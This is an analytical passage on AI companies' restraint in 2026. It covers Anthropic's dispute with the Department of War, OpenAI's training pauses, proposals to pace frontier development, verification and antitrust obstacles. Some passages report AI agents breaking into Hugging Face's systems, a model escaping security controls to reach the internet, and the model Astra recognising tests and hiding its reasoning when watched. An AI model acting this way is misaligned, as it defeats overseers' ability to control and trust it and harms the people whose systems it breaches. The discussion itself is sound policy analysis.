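Anthropic paid for campaigning because the other side was doing so, which makes this a case of matching. The reciprocity argument is stronger here than it was for loosened safeguards. A company that spends nothing on elections while its opponents spend freely is at a disadvantage, and a politician who sees Bores attacked and undefended has a reason to avoid the subject. The main third parties are voters, who see more advertising from companies with a stake in the result but can ignore it and still vote as they choose.

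But money is what Alexander called a symmetric weapon, since it buys as much advertising for a bad policy as for a good one. Anthropic's donation also invited suspicion that the company was paying for regulations that would suit it.

### Anthropic refuses the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is the clearest test of replacement in the AI industry so far. Anthropic let the military use Claude on classified networks but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

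Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Amodei until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract and to designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would keep military contractors from using its products in their work for the department. He also threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate under the 1950 Defense Production Act. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He said that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also said that two of the threats were contradictory, because the supply chain designation implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act implied that it was essential. He offered to help the department move smoothly to another supplier.

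On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the department's classified networks. Musk's xAI had already accepted the "lawful purpose" terms.

So another company did take the work, as the replacement argument predicts, but it is less clear that this company was less scrupulous than Anthropic. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and that the agreement reflected them. OpenAI also claimed that its safeguards were stronger than those in Anthropic's earlier contract. But it had accepted "all lawful purposes", and critics replied that the law permits a great deal of surveillance, such as buying people's location data from commercial brokers. OpenAI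 published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders could not determine who was right.

A few days later, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the department then added an explicit ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal seems to have improved its replacement's terms by drawing the attention of the public and OpenAI's own staff to them. Rotblat had no such effect when he left Los Alamos because his colleagues did not know why he was going.

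Anthropic could have stayed only by giving up its two restrictions, which were the reason for preferring it to other suppliers. This answers a supporter of the replacement argument who might say that it should have stayed to restrain the military from inside. Similarly, George can slow down weapons research only if his employer lets him work slowly. If the employer requires him to work fast, he has no better reason to take the job than the keener chemist has.

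The department could replace Anthropic easily because OpenAI and xAI were willing to step in. If OpenAI had also refused, the department would have had fewer good models available and a stronger reason to compromise. Altman said he had acted partly to calm the dispute, and he asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. He may have been sincere, but his quick deal also meant that the department lost less by punishing Anthropic.

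Refusing was risky for Anthropic but did not ruin it. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Many consumers took Anthropic's side, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American app store.

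### OpenAI pauses some of its training

OpenAI held back several times later that year without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks. It also kept on hold its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many other Astra projects had to wait until they met a stricter security standard.

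In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause had "a real competitive cost". The company gives no figure for this cost, and no outsider seems to have measured it.

The pauses count against the claim that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. OpenAI paused without a promise from Anthropic or Google, and it remained one of the leading companies. But it acted after its own systems had misbehaved, when continuing might have damaged the company as well as the public. Pausing over a danger that has not yet caused an incident is harder.

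A pause also did not mean that the resulting model was safe. According to Rodriguez, outside testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of safety. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading that reasoning. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She thinks companies hesitate to be the first to slow down because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers.

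### The call to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted a slower pace. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the phrase to mean controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a given level of capability.

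In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for having become more cautious. AI was now helping to build its successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He urged every developer to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

He proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but he left limits on speed to be agreed with others. This is a sensible division between what a company does alone and what it does only if others do too. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, and the evaluators can then check whether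 it is keeping any later promise to slow down.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Altman's promise is good evidence for the "race to the top", because within days a rival had promised to copy a specific practice. General support is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't require a company to do anything.

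Governments were less receptive. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that such statements make agreement harder, because a country that expects the winner to take everything has little reason to accept second place. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's plan gave some grounds for that reading, since it combined a slowdown with tighter controls on the chips China can buy.

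Anthropic itself kept releasing models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The releases did not strictly contradict Amodei's position, because he had said that pacing did not mean stopping, but they meant that rivals could see Anthropic's new products more easily than its restraint.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay *pretraining* its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to make its models behave as intended more reliably and to protect their *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that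 Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic said it also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It said it was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. It also said it had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

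Amodei calls a six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its rival, six weeks would be nearly half the lead. But the delay to the finished model may be shorter, since researchers can use the time to improve their data and methods.

Anthropic's other new restriction is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it immediately. METR, which spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

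The 14-day wait delays progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose they work at twice their unaided speed with that model and would work at 2.4 times their unaided speed with the new one. Over two weeks they lose 5.6 days of unaided work (14 × 0.4), which they can make up in about 2.3 days with the new model (5.6 ÷ 2.4). Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. At the same speeds, a 90-day wait would delay progress by 15 days. The rule may be more useful for giving safety teams a head start than for slowing progress.

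On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own essay. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would loosen as safety techniques improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI says it has been making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind.

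OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure is better. The company began publishing its own figures as a first step. But later training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its perplexity. OpenAI accepts that other tests would be needed too. The essay names no threshold, date or enforcement body.

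Both companies thus asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. Anthropic also announced a delay that did not depend on whether others delayed. Google made no comparable announcement that week. Constantin notes that the day before the two essays appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September, but his company was now citing self-improvement, which Amodei wanted to slow down, as an achievement.

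### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The article adds that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and had listed the delay among the risks to its business.

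The October disclosure makes it likely that Anthropic did delay something, because a company that makes false statements to investors before a share sale risks prosecution and lawsuits. The disclosure does not show how long Anthropic would otherwise have taken, or whether the delay made the next model any safer.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though an index company was adding them to its indexes at the same time, which forces some funds to buy. Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model from the public between February and June may be a better example of restraint that set the company back. Amodei later said that it had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead, but that is also his own estimate.

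A slowdown in AI development is hard to verify from a distance because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The New Indian Express compares this problem with the one behind the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect them there.

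Evaluators inside a company could do better by looking at the records of training runs and checking which teams used a new model during the 14 days. But Zvi Mowshowitz says that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's visit to Anthropic ended in October, before the announcement, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also has not said that an outsider will audit compliance with the 14-day rule.

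### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and his colleagues were sincere. Their sincerity does not settle whether the accusation is right, because people can honestly believe in a rule that also helps them.

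Tech Trenches argues more specifically that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, resident evaluators and long waits, while a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would face much the same costs with far less money. The article also describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately in Congress until the draft leaked in October 2026. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of very large damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules, including, according to critics, parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed.

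The draft is better evidence of self-interest than the timing of Amodei's essays. But Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed. Some of what he now proposes would also hurt his own company. A waiting period before using a new model for research would most burden the companies that rely most on AI to do their research, including Anthropic. If Congress adopted the waiting period and dropped the heavy paperwork, regulatory capture would be a poor explanation of the result.

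A selfish motive would not make a safety rule wrong, but it is a reason for legislators to take evidence from people who don't own shares in the companies.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

Even if Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want a slower pace, American antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on one. Any company may lawfully slow down alone, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay their products could look like a cartel.

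Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to train their models more slowly might have to make much the same argument.

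Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious when companies agree to hold back a technology. In 1969 the American government accused the big car manufacturers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. Such an agreement can protect the public or cheat it, and the companies that made it should not be the ones to judge which it does.

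Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and his plan includes an antitrust waiver. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him saying that he wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, because passing laws takes time. Shared tests and safety standards are legally safer than an agreed limit on the speed of AI development, especially if outsiders help set them.

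Before the present alarm, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the annual growth of frontier capability, with a new organisation to enforce the limit. More than three years later, neither the limit nor the organisation exists. A law could impose the same limit on every American developer without a private agreement between them, but Congress would have to pass it. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift.
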